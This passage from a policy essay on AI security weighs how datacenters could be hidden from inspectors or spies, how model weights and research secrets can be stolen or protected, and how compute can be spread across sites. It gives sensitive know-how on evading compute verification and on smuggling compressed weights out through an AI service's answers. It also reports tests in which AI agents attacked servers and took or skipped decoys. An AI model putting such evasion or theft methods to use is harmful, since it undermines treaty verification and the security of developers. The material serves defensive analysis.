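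Epoch AI's power estimates are accurate enough for a foreign planner, but they can be wrong. The cooling model could in theory be off by a factor of two, although Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft datacenter in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 American sites, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, when it was announced in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). In September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). By 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The remaining compute is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before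 2024 and has not looked closely at the many sites below 100 megawatts.

China is a much bigger gap. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of open sources. Part of the reason is that China has less to find. About 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. The project also began with American sites and depends heavily on permits, which governments elsewhere often don't publish. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the main visual clues. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* says that an older database conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures, partly so that owners don't remove the information from public view.

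Analysts can still measure a large Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei datacenter in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The researchers saw the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images and inferred that the first building was working in June 2025. They later saw water vapour above some of the cooling towers and cars parked outside another building, and found a completion date for the next building in a local government announcement. But China had held an official ceremony at the site in 2023, so Horinger does not show whether outsiders could find a datacenter that China wanted to hide.

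### Hiding who uses a datacenter

Companies often buy land for datacenters through shell companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2018 the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a datacenter developer called Sharka LLC. Two months later the city revealed that Sharka was Google. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's datacenters used, then gave up in December 2022 and released the figures. Both secrets came out within about a year of people starting to ask, and neither involved hiding the site itself.

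A datacenter's tenants can stay secret for longer than the site itself. AI developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says they often don't disclose who uses which site. It labels its claims about owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that some American construction records are not public because state and local laws vary. But some tenants are publicly known, including OpenAI at the Abilene site and Anthropic at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

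The activity inside a datacenter is the hardest thing for outsiders to discover. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI datacenters from other datacenters, let alone reveal which model is running. Someone with access to the power meter may learn more. Baker and colleagues suggest that the pattern of power use may show whether the chips are developing a model or serving customers.

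Keeping secret which datacenter hosts a training run could protect that run from sabotage. An attacker who knows where all of a company's datacenters are still has to work out which one to hit, as Soviet planners would have had to do with the MX shelters. But a company has far fewer large datacenters than the Air Force planned shelters, and they differ greatly in size. According to Epoch AI, only three known sites have more than 700 megawatts of computing equipment: New Carlisle, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Abilene. An attacker looking for Anthropic's largest training run would probably start with New Carlisle and might well be right. This secrecy is more valuable for smaller projects, which could be at any of dozens of sites.

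### How small a hidden site has to be

Researchers call AI chips run in secret "dark compute". They study it mostly because treaties limiting AI development would depend on inspectors finding hidden sites, but spies looking for targets would use many of the same clues.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, asked how small a datacenter would have to be to escape each method of detection. They compared the cooling equipment and power use of datacenters of different sizes with those of ordinary American buildings.

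| Size in H100-equivalents | Power and heat | What an observer could see outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

According to one analysis, satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if their owners don't try to hide them. Below that size, sites quickly become hard to tell apart from other buildings. Power records also become less useful for finding smaller sites, because the world has between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

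The 10,000 figure depends on one study of satellite images. Its software recognised every datacenter above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, but four sites are too few to locate the detection limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They also estimate that around a million of the world's AI chips are unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. This limit is very generous, because a government would have to gather all of these chips in one place to reach it.

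### Four disguises

An ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest disguise for a site of 10,000 chips or more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) points out that equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. A large building is a better disguise than a small one because cooling towers look normal on it. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

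A large factory can also hide a datacenter's power use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that a datacenter can escape notice behind another customer's meter if that customer uses at least five times as much electricity as the datacenter. Training a model with 10^27 operations (individual calculations) within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide a datacenter of that size, including refineries, steel mills, smelters and chip factories. Inspectors could visit all of them in a few months.

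That is reassuring to a government looking for a rogue company, but much less so to a foreign intelligence service. A state that hides its own datacenter controls the electricity records and doesn't have to satisfy the fivefold rule. It only has to make the site look like a factory from above and keep the workers quiet.

If a datacenter is in a mine, the rock hides its chips from satellites, and the owner can pass off the digging and deliveries as mining. Technicians can also walk in and make repairs. But the owner still needs a river or lake to carry off the heat, or cooling towers that satellites can see.

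Sensors can detect underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to make secret underground datacenters less likely. The sensors have to be nearby, so an intelligence service would first have to know which mine to examine, and the owner could reduce the vibration with dampers. A mine hides a datacenter well from satellites, but it takes longer to prepare than a factory, and the owner may need an innocent explanation for the power lines and the warm water.

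Seawater would both cool a datacenter on the sea floor and hide it. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, far less than undersea cables already carry. They assume it would consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Existing underwater datacenters are far smaller. Microsoft's main test, off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts.

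Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a datacenter underwater. Fewer than 1 per cent of Microsoft's underwater servers failed over two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the pod contained dry nitrogen and no people. But nobody could repair the failed servers until a ship raised the pod. Large training runs need constant repairs, often to the optical links between machines, which nitrogen does not protect. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

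Once the pods are running, they are hard to find. At a depth of 35 metres the current would spread the heat, and Teague and colleagues calculate that the surface would usually warm by less than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. In calm summer water, however, the surface could warm by as much as 2.4 degrees, which would give the site away. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might detect them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the sensor would usually have to be inside the owner's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

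Installing a datacenter underwater would be hard to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables a large cluster needs. These ships carry radio transponders, and analysts can use radar satellites to find ships that have switched theirs off. Repair ships would also have to keep returning to the same patch of sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that a factory or a mine would be a much easier place to hide one. An underwater site would also be vulnerable if somebody found it, as the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed.

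**Many small sites.** An owner can split a training run among "islands" of chips in different buildings. Each island trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall considered islands of 16 to 2,048 H100s in the United States. The smallest would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 households, so it would stand out in a home. About 943,000 commercial buildings use more than that on average, but few do so around the clock. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only 0.8 per cent had an almost constant load. Electricity companies already find illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia, by Parshall's estimate, cannabis growers once stole power at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with customers' meter readings, and eventually cut the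 theft by more than 80 per cent.

A careful owner would hide each island behind the meter of a larger business. Inspectors would then have to visit businesses that might host one at random. Parshall calculated how many visits they would need each year for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island within two years.

| Size of training run | 16 chips per island | 128 chips per island | 2,048 chips per island |
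|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 islands, 24,112 visits a year | 2 islands, 8,239 visits | 1 island, 329 visits |
| 10^26 operations | 131 islands, 2,649 visits | 18 islands, 1,627 visits | 1 island, 329 visits |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 islands, 267 visits | 174 islands, 181 visits | 12 islands, 77 visits |

Splitting a large training run into more islands gives limited protection, because inspectors have more islands to find. About 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip island. At 2,649 visits a year, inspectors would check about 2.3 per cent of them in two years, so any one island would have a 97.7 per cent chance of escaping detection. For a run split into 131 islands, the chance that all would escape is 0.977 to the power of 131, or about 5 per cent. Finding one island might also lead inspectors to the others.

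The figures apply only if inspectors always recognise an island when they visit. If owners could also hide small islands inside much larger businesses, the number of visits would rise to 39,966 a year for the smallest run in the table, 6,748 for the middle one and 804 for the largest. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The method also leaves out power that owners generate themselves.

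People who work on the sites could also reveal them. Parshall expects each 16-chip island to need about one repair visit a year, so 131 islands would keep one or two technicians busy. Electricians and building staff might notice something unusual. MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers frontier-scale training in clusters small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's proposed rules. This would take tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report them.

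All of this assumes that the inspectors can get electricity records and enter buildings. A foreign intelligence service can do neither openly, and it could not pick out a container of 100 chips from above. A government that hid small islands of chips in its own country would mainly have to worry about its staff, its chip suppliers and hackers.

### Where concealment stops working

A private company in the United States probably can't hide even 10,000 H100-equivalents for long, because it needs permits and power, and the builders can talk to journalists. The federal government could keep the paperwork for a military site secret, but it couldn't hide the cooling towers.

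China is in a stronger position to hide a datacenter because it controls its airspace, electricity records and local press, has many large factories and mines, and makes some of its own AI chips. A determined effort might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Towards the upper end, it would have to disguise more than 100 megawatts of heat and keep thousands of people quiet, and local officials have published details of other datacenters. American intelligence would almost certainly notice a site several times larger before it was finished.

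Smaller states have fewer hiding places and usually have to import their chips. The manufacturer would notice an order for 100,000 chips, and the American government probably would too. Such a state could probably conceal only a much smaller site, unless it bought through smugglers or had help from a country that makes chips.

Even the largest plausible hidden site would be small by current standards. The leading datacenters had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, while Colossus 2 now has 1.1 million, and the record has been doubling every seven months. A state that relied on concealment could therefore put only about a tenth as much computing power in one place as its rivals. On Parshall's assumptions, though, 100,000 H100s could still finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about five months.

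## Hiding weights and research secrets

A datacenter's cooling equipment reveals its location, but a hard drive on a shelf gives off no heat and needs no staff. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses 1.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) as the rough size of GPT-4. At 16 bits each, they take up 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. An owner could keep a backup in any of thousands of offices or bank vaults, and satellite images would not show which one.

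The copies in use are much harder to hide. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy of this model needs about 45 chips. A service with 45,000 chips would hold about 1,000 copies, often in datacenters that outsiders can identify. Concealment therefore suits a reserve copy, which protects the owner against losing the weights, but it does little against theft because a thief can target the machines that answer customers' questions.

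Small files also help a thief hide the theft. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has broken into a public AI service and smuggles the weights out in its ordinary answers to up to 200,000 fake accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, and the thief can use a tenth of that data, the full file takes about 6,000 days. With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, the thief has a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the file 32-fold cuts the time to about 188 days and raises the chance of finishing unnoticed to 83 per cent.

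It is less certain whether the compressed copy would be worth stealing. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly 16-fold, and after some repair training it scored 54.9 on a standard knowledge test, down only slightly from 56.5 before compression. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed slightly less but given much less repair training, fell from 70.5 to 48.5. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

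### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should cause its owner no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The general form of Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it, is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Only the key has to stay secret because it is short, few people need it, and the owner can change it quickly, while many people learn how the system works and replacing it is hard.

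The draft SL5 standard is consistent with this principle. It is public, and its protections rely on keys, guards and physical limits on outgoing data rather than on the attacker's ignorance.

Hiding a drive protects its contents less well than encrypting it. If an owner puts an unencrypted drive in one of 10,000 bank boxes, there are about as many possible locations as there are 13-bit keys, while strong encryption keys have 256 bits. Breaking into a bank box takes far more effort than testing a key on a computer, but a spy would not have to search at random, because it would be easier to follow or bribe whoever put the drive there. If the owner encrypts the drive first, a thief who finds it can't read it without the key, and the owner only has to hide the 32-byte key.

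In 2023, Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a server could keep rearranging a model's weights so that fragments stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this defence, which breaks Kerckhoffs's principle. The model works as before because the changes cancel out. For example, a model uses two of its weight matrices, Q and K, only through their product, QᵀK, so the server can multiply K by a secret matrix and Q by the transpose of that matrix's inverse without changing the product.

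A thief who knows about the scheme can line up the stolen fragments without the secret matrix, because the matrix product is the same every day and can serve as a common reference. Brown and colleagues got one layer of a small model working again within tens of training steps. Rebuilding the whole model this way seemed much harder, so the rearrangement might still slow a thief down.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. It does not require owners to publish everything. Secrecy can still be a useful addition to such a defence, because the attacker has to spend time looking around and may get caught doing so. The drawback is that fewer outsiders can look for flaws in the defence.

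### Decoy weights and planted files

Unlike the MX missile's decoys, a decoy weight file costs little more than the drive that stores it. It could set off an alarm or waste a thief's effort.

Suppose a server holds ten model files, nine of them decoys, and opening a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ends the theft. A thief who opens files at random has a 32 per cent chance of reaching the real one. The decoys give no protection if an insider tells the thief which file is real.

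NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a prototype alarm for model files. An engineer adds a hidden instruction to a model file and leaves the file where no honest user would open it. When somebody loads the file, the instruction looks up a unique internet address, which alerts the owner. The method requires Pickle, a file format that can run code as it loads. NVIDIA prefers safer formats for real models, so a careful thief might be suspicious of a Pickle file. A thief who loads the file on a computer with no internet connection would not trigger the alert.

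An intruder may be able to tell real weights from decoys without opening the files, because thousands of chips load the real weights, while a decoy sits idle unless the owner uses computing power to run it. The thief can also run a stolen file and compare its answers with those of the public service. The thief can't make that comparison for an unreleased model, but would still notice if the file performed badly. The most convincing decoy is therefore a capable model, perhaps one the owner has retired, which gives the thief something of value. The decoy might still benefit the owner if the thief has time to copy only one file before being discovered.

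Attackers increasingly use AI agents, and the evidence on how agents respond to decoys is mixed. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a small model attacking a test server that had decoys beside a genuine weakness. The model ignored every decoy and reached its target in six requests. The researchers ran only one session for each type of defence, so the result shows that an agent can skip bait but not how often agents do. They then replaced the leaked password itself with bait, which put the bait on the attacker's path. In other tests in 2026, leading models took obvious bait, including one that had noted it might be a trap.

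*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) sets two requirements for deception. The attacker must be unable to tell the false from the real with the observations available, and the deception must stay useful after the attacker learns of it. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to decoys. Decoy files that trigger an alarm can meet the second requirement, because a thief who knows that most of the files are fake still has to choose one.

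Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, built the deception into the weights. The models behave normally until somebody removes their safety training, and then many of their answers to dangerous requests contain serious errors. This worked in seven of eight openly released models. An attacker could recover some correct answers by asking repeatedly, and the method fails if an unaltered copy of the model is public. *HoneypotNet* uses a similar idea against people who copy a model through its outputs.

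No frontier developer has said publicly that it uses decoy weights. Some may use them anyway, because security teams rarely describe their traps. But a company that wanted to deter thieves could announce that it had decoys without saying which files they were.

Hidden marks in the real weights may be more practical. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second on one chip to embed a 128-bit code recording when and where the owner made a copy. They could still read the code perfectly after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark does not prevent theft, but it could show which site the copy came from if the owner later obtained the stolen file.

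Planted documents have a longer record than decoy weights. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, wrote fake files about a missile defence network called SDInet. An intruder stayed connected to read them, which helped investigators trace the call to West Germany.

An AI developer could plant a false training recipe in the same way. This might work better than decoy weights, because a thief can check a model by asking it questions but may need an expensive training run to check a recipe. But the developer's own researchers would have to know which recipes were false.

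### Why research secrets are harder to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, including model designs, training methods and ways to run models cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements would gain roughly as much as it would from tripling its chips.

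Weights have to be on servers, but their owner can keep them off every laptop. Research insights are harder to contain because they are in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who use them. Many are small enough to remember, so limiting outgoing data does not stop them from leaking. An owner also cannot replace a leaked insight the way it would replace a leaked key.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from the earlier RAND study of weights. The six new ones include questioning former employees, coaxing details out of current ones, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts at their workshop were most worried about human spying and careless talk. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or former employees. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might also reveal one team's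 secrets to another.

Their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each builds on the protection for weights below it. The main difference is the use of compartments. They give the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data.

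| Level | Main additions | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection and monitoring of important computers | Opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Asks a manager, who obtains a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments with code names, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Receives a summary through a channel that logs transfers and flags unusual ones |
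| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel, review of publications | Receives a summary that two people have approved and that carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, staff with security clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Asks an administrator without knowing who works on the recipe; the answer arrives on a drive under a two-person rule |

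ISL4 also includes canary traps, which are slightly different versions of a secret document given to different people or teams. If one version appears outside the company, its details show which person or team it came from. The trap works best when a secret leaks to the press or a careless competitor, because a state that quietly uses a stolen recipe may never reveal which version it has.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, which add little burden. ISL3 noticeably restricts daily work, and the top two levels would change how a company operates. Their experts agreed only on the lower levels. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential.

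OpenAI used "information tenting" for o1, an early reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites a 2025 Financial Times report. Under this practice, employees can discuss a project only with colleagues who have clearance for it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited former intelligence staff.

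In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. RAND treats eavesdropping as a much more serious threat to insights than to weights, because recording conversations is a poor way to steal weights.

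### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stricter secrecy in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays. He expected AI that could do the work of AI researchers within a few years. He argued that if China stole the weights of such a system, it could automate its own research and erase the American lead, and both countries would then race with no time to make their systems safe.

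Aschenbrenner argued that companies had to protect their research secrets even sooner than their weights. The weights of a 2024 model would soon be obsolete, but researchers were already developing the methods behind its successors. He estimated that these secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. Thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks, and some talked about them at parties. The Google engineer who took the chip design documents had pasted their contents into Apple Notes and saved the notes as PDFs without raising an immediate alarm.

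Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected because only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. Trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour-long conversation. But these firms mostly face competitors rather than intelligence services, and many can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. California, where most leading American AI developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a rival.

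Aschenbrenner proposed measures well beyond what a company could do alone. All datacenters would be cut off from outside networks, even the ones that run finished models, because automated researchers would work there. Human researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He cited a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights from a company that made an all-out effort by itself, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

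Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research. He argued that a 10 per cent slowdown may hurt one company competing with others, but if all of a country's companies accept it, the country keeps most of its lead. It would lose the whole lead if it lost its secrets.

This can be checked with RAND's figure of threefold progress a year. Over two years, American methods would become nine times more efficient, or about seven times if secrecy measures slowed research by 10 per cent. If everything would leak without the measures, the advantage would disappear, so the slowdown would clearly be worth accepting. If only half of the progress would leak without them, the country would keep a threefold advantage, and the measures would still be worthwhile if they cut the leaked share to below about 44 per cent. Measures that halved the speed of research would leave at most a threefold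 advantage even if they stopped every leak. The calculation assumes that the rival discovers nothing by itself, which makes secrecy look more valuable than it is.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Hiding a fact can thus leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, although the German project had other problems too.

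The Soviet Union's experience supports the opposite conclusion. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this silence meant the Americans must be working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb despite the project's wartime security.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no public evidence settles whether he was right.

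### What compartments cost

Compartments slow research because good ideas often combine work from several teams. At ISL2, a manager can get a summary for the researcher who chooses training data, but somebody has to decide what that researcher needs. If the summary leaves out an important detail, neither team may notice. At ISL5, nobody in a top compartment can belong to another one, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly difficult for AI research.

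ISL5 would restrict the most sensitive insights to people with one country's security clearance or an equivalent check, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Those who qualified would have to accept limits on travel and publication, and perhaps live on site. If a company introduced these rules suddenly, anyone who left because of them would take its secrets with them. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted companies to tighten security gradually, before a crisis forced them to act.

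Compartments also make internal criticism harder. An employee who knows only one part of a project may not see that the whole is dangerous, and a colleague who could judge the danger may lack clearance. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers whose dissent is changing OpenAI and Anthropic. Such dissent would be much harder to organise if researchers could not discuss their work outside their compartment.

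Rules that protect secrets from spies can also be used against critics. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). According to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, the dismissals raised questions about oversight and independent testing. Outsiders struggle to judge such disputes because the evidence is confidential.

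RAND's framework requires a protected whistleblower channel from ISL2 upwards and introduces formal compartments only at a higher level. The channel would need people with access to every compartment, or nobody could investigate complaints about the most secret work. Those people would be valuable targets for foreign intelligence services.

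## Dispersing compute and copies of the weights

The largest datacenters are too big to hide, and hardening them against a powerful state is slow and expensive. Their owners can still spread the chips over many sites, so that losing one does not end the project. But each site that runs the model normally needs a full copy of its weights, so every extra site gives a thief another place to steal them.

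### How many sites should hold the weights?

Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of knocking out any given site, and spies have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any site that holds them. If what happens at one site doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one of n sites survives the attack is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

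| Sites holding the weights | At least one site survives | At least one theft in the year | A site survives and nobody steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 68% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost certain | 64% | 36% |

The first few sites provide nearly all of the protection against destruction. After the fourth, each new site increases the risk of theft more than it reduces the risk of destruction.

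The last column assumes an attack is certain that year, which makes dispersal look better than it usually is, because spies try to steal weights every year but wars are rare. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, an owner with one site has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both disasters, and an owner with two has an 88 per cent chance. With these numbers, a second site is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above about 19 per cent a year. This calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad. A government that feared losing its own AI more than sharing it with a rival would accept more sites.

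One surviving copy of the weights preserves the whole model, but one surviving site out of five preserves only a fifth of the compute. If each site independently has an even chance of being destroyed, half of the chips survive on average, however many sites the owner builds. Dispersal makes it less likely that all or none of the chips survive. The chance of losing everything falls from 50 per cent with one site to 3 per cent with five.

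An encrypted backup in a vault is enough for the weights to survive an attack. Keeping working copies at many sites also lets the surviving chips keep working without delay.

### One attack on every site

Sites rarely fail independently. Iran's strikes on neighbouring AWS datacenters in the Gulf showed how one attacker can disable several sites that were meant to back each other up. Sites much farther apart can also fail together if they run the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and a saboteur who took over a similar update system could do the same on purpose.

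If there is a 30 per cent chance that a single attack disables every site at once, the owner's chance of keeping at least one running cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many sites there are. Putting sites farther apart protects against drones, but not against a shared flaw in the cooling controllers or a dishonest administrator with access to all the sites.

Shared weaknesses affect theft differently. If 20 sites are so alike that a thief who can enter one can enter them all, and a thief who fails at one fails everywhere, the yearly risk of theft stays at 5 per cent instead of rising to 64 per cent. Using different hardware and software at each site makes it harder to stop all the sites at once, but it gives a thief more kinds of flaw to exploit, and a thief needs only one copy. Variety helps against theft when the thief has to defeat every kind of equipment in turn, as with the two encryption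 devices on each link in the draft SL5 standard.

### Splitting a training run

A finished model is easy to spread over many sites, since each site can serve its own customers. Training is much harder to split because all the chips work on the same weights.

In the usual method, data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of a large batch of text. From this it calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every weight. The sites average their gradients, make the same adjustment and move on to the next batch. At every step, perhaps millions of times during a run, they exchange an amount of data about the size of the model.

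Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 datacenters in the eastern United States. The datacenters would sit beside existing gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect them. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds, so the sites would have to exchange gradients within about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 per cent to the training time.

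Distance is a minor problem, because a signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is much harder to handle, because neighbouring sites would need links of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost only $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the datacenters. The server racks would cost another $150 billion. The training run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

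The network would cost far less than burying a datacenter, but it doesn't protect the run from sabotage by itself. Every site has to wait for all the others at each step, so an attacker can stall the run by disabling any one of the 23 sites. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of a serious interruption during the run, the chance of at least one would be 69 per cent. The operators could continue without the damaged site, but they would first have to detect the failure and reorganise the work.

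**Training with less communication.** Google's researchers have developed a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Each site, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. The learners then work out how far each copy has moved from the shared starting point and average the results:

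Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of learners, θ_start is the weights they all started from, and θ_m is learner m's weights at the end of the round. A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the learners begin the next round from there. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that learners in the original DiLoCo work could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

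*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that removes the need for learners to wait for each other. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step. A central synchroniser merges the fragments from whichever learners have sent them and sends back the result. A learner that fails drops out and, when it returns, copies the current state from a healthy one.

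The team simulated the bandwidth that eight datacenters would need to train a five-billion-parameter model, with one second of computation per step. The columns show the share of time the chips spend computing rather than waiting for data.

| Method | 50% computing | 95% computing | 99% computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 85 Gbps | 198 Gbps | 391 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.0 Gbps | 3.3 Gbps | 3.8 Gbps |
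| Decoupled DiLoCo, updates rounded to 4 bits | 0.26 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | 0.94 Gbps |

Rounding the updates further, to two bits, badly damaged the model. If bandwidth grows in proportion to model size, a model of 1.8 trillion parameters would need about 300 gigabits per second at 95 per cent, compared with 71 terabits per second for data parallelism. An owner could rent 300 gigabits per second on existing cables, but would need a dedicated network for 71 terabits.

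*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across four regions of the United States, over links that carried only two to five gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same datacenter, and more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same links. Douillard and colleagues call that last comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

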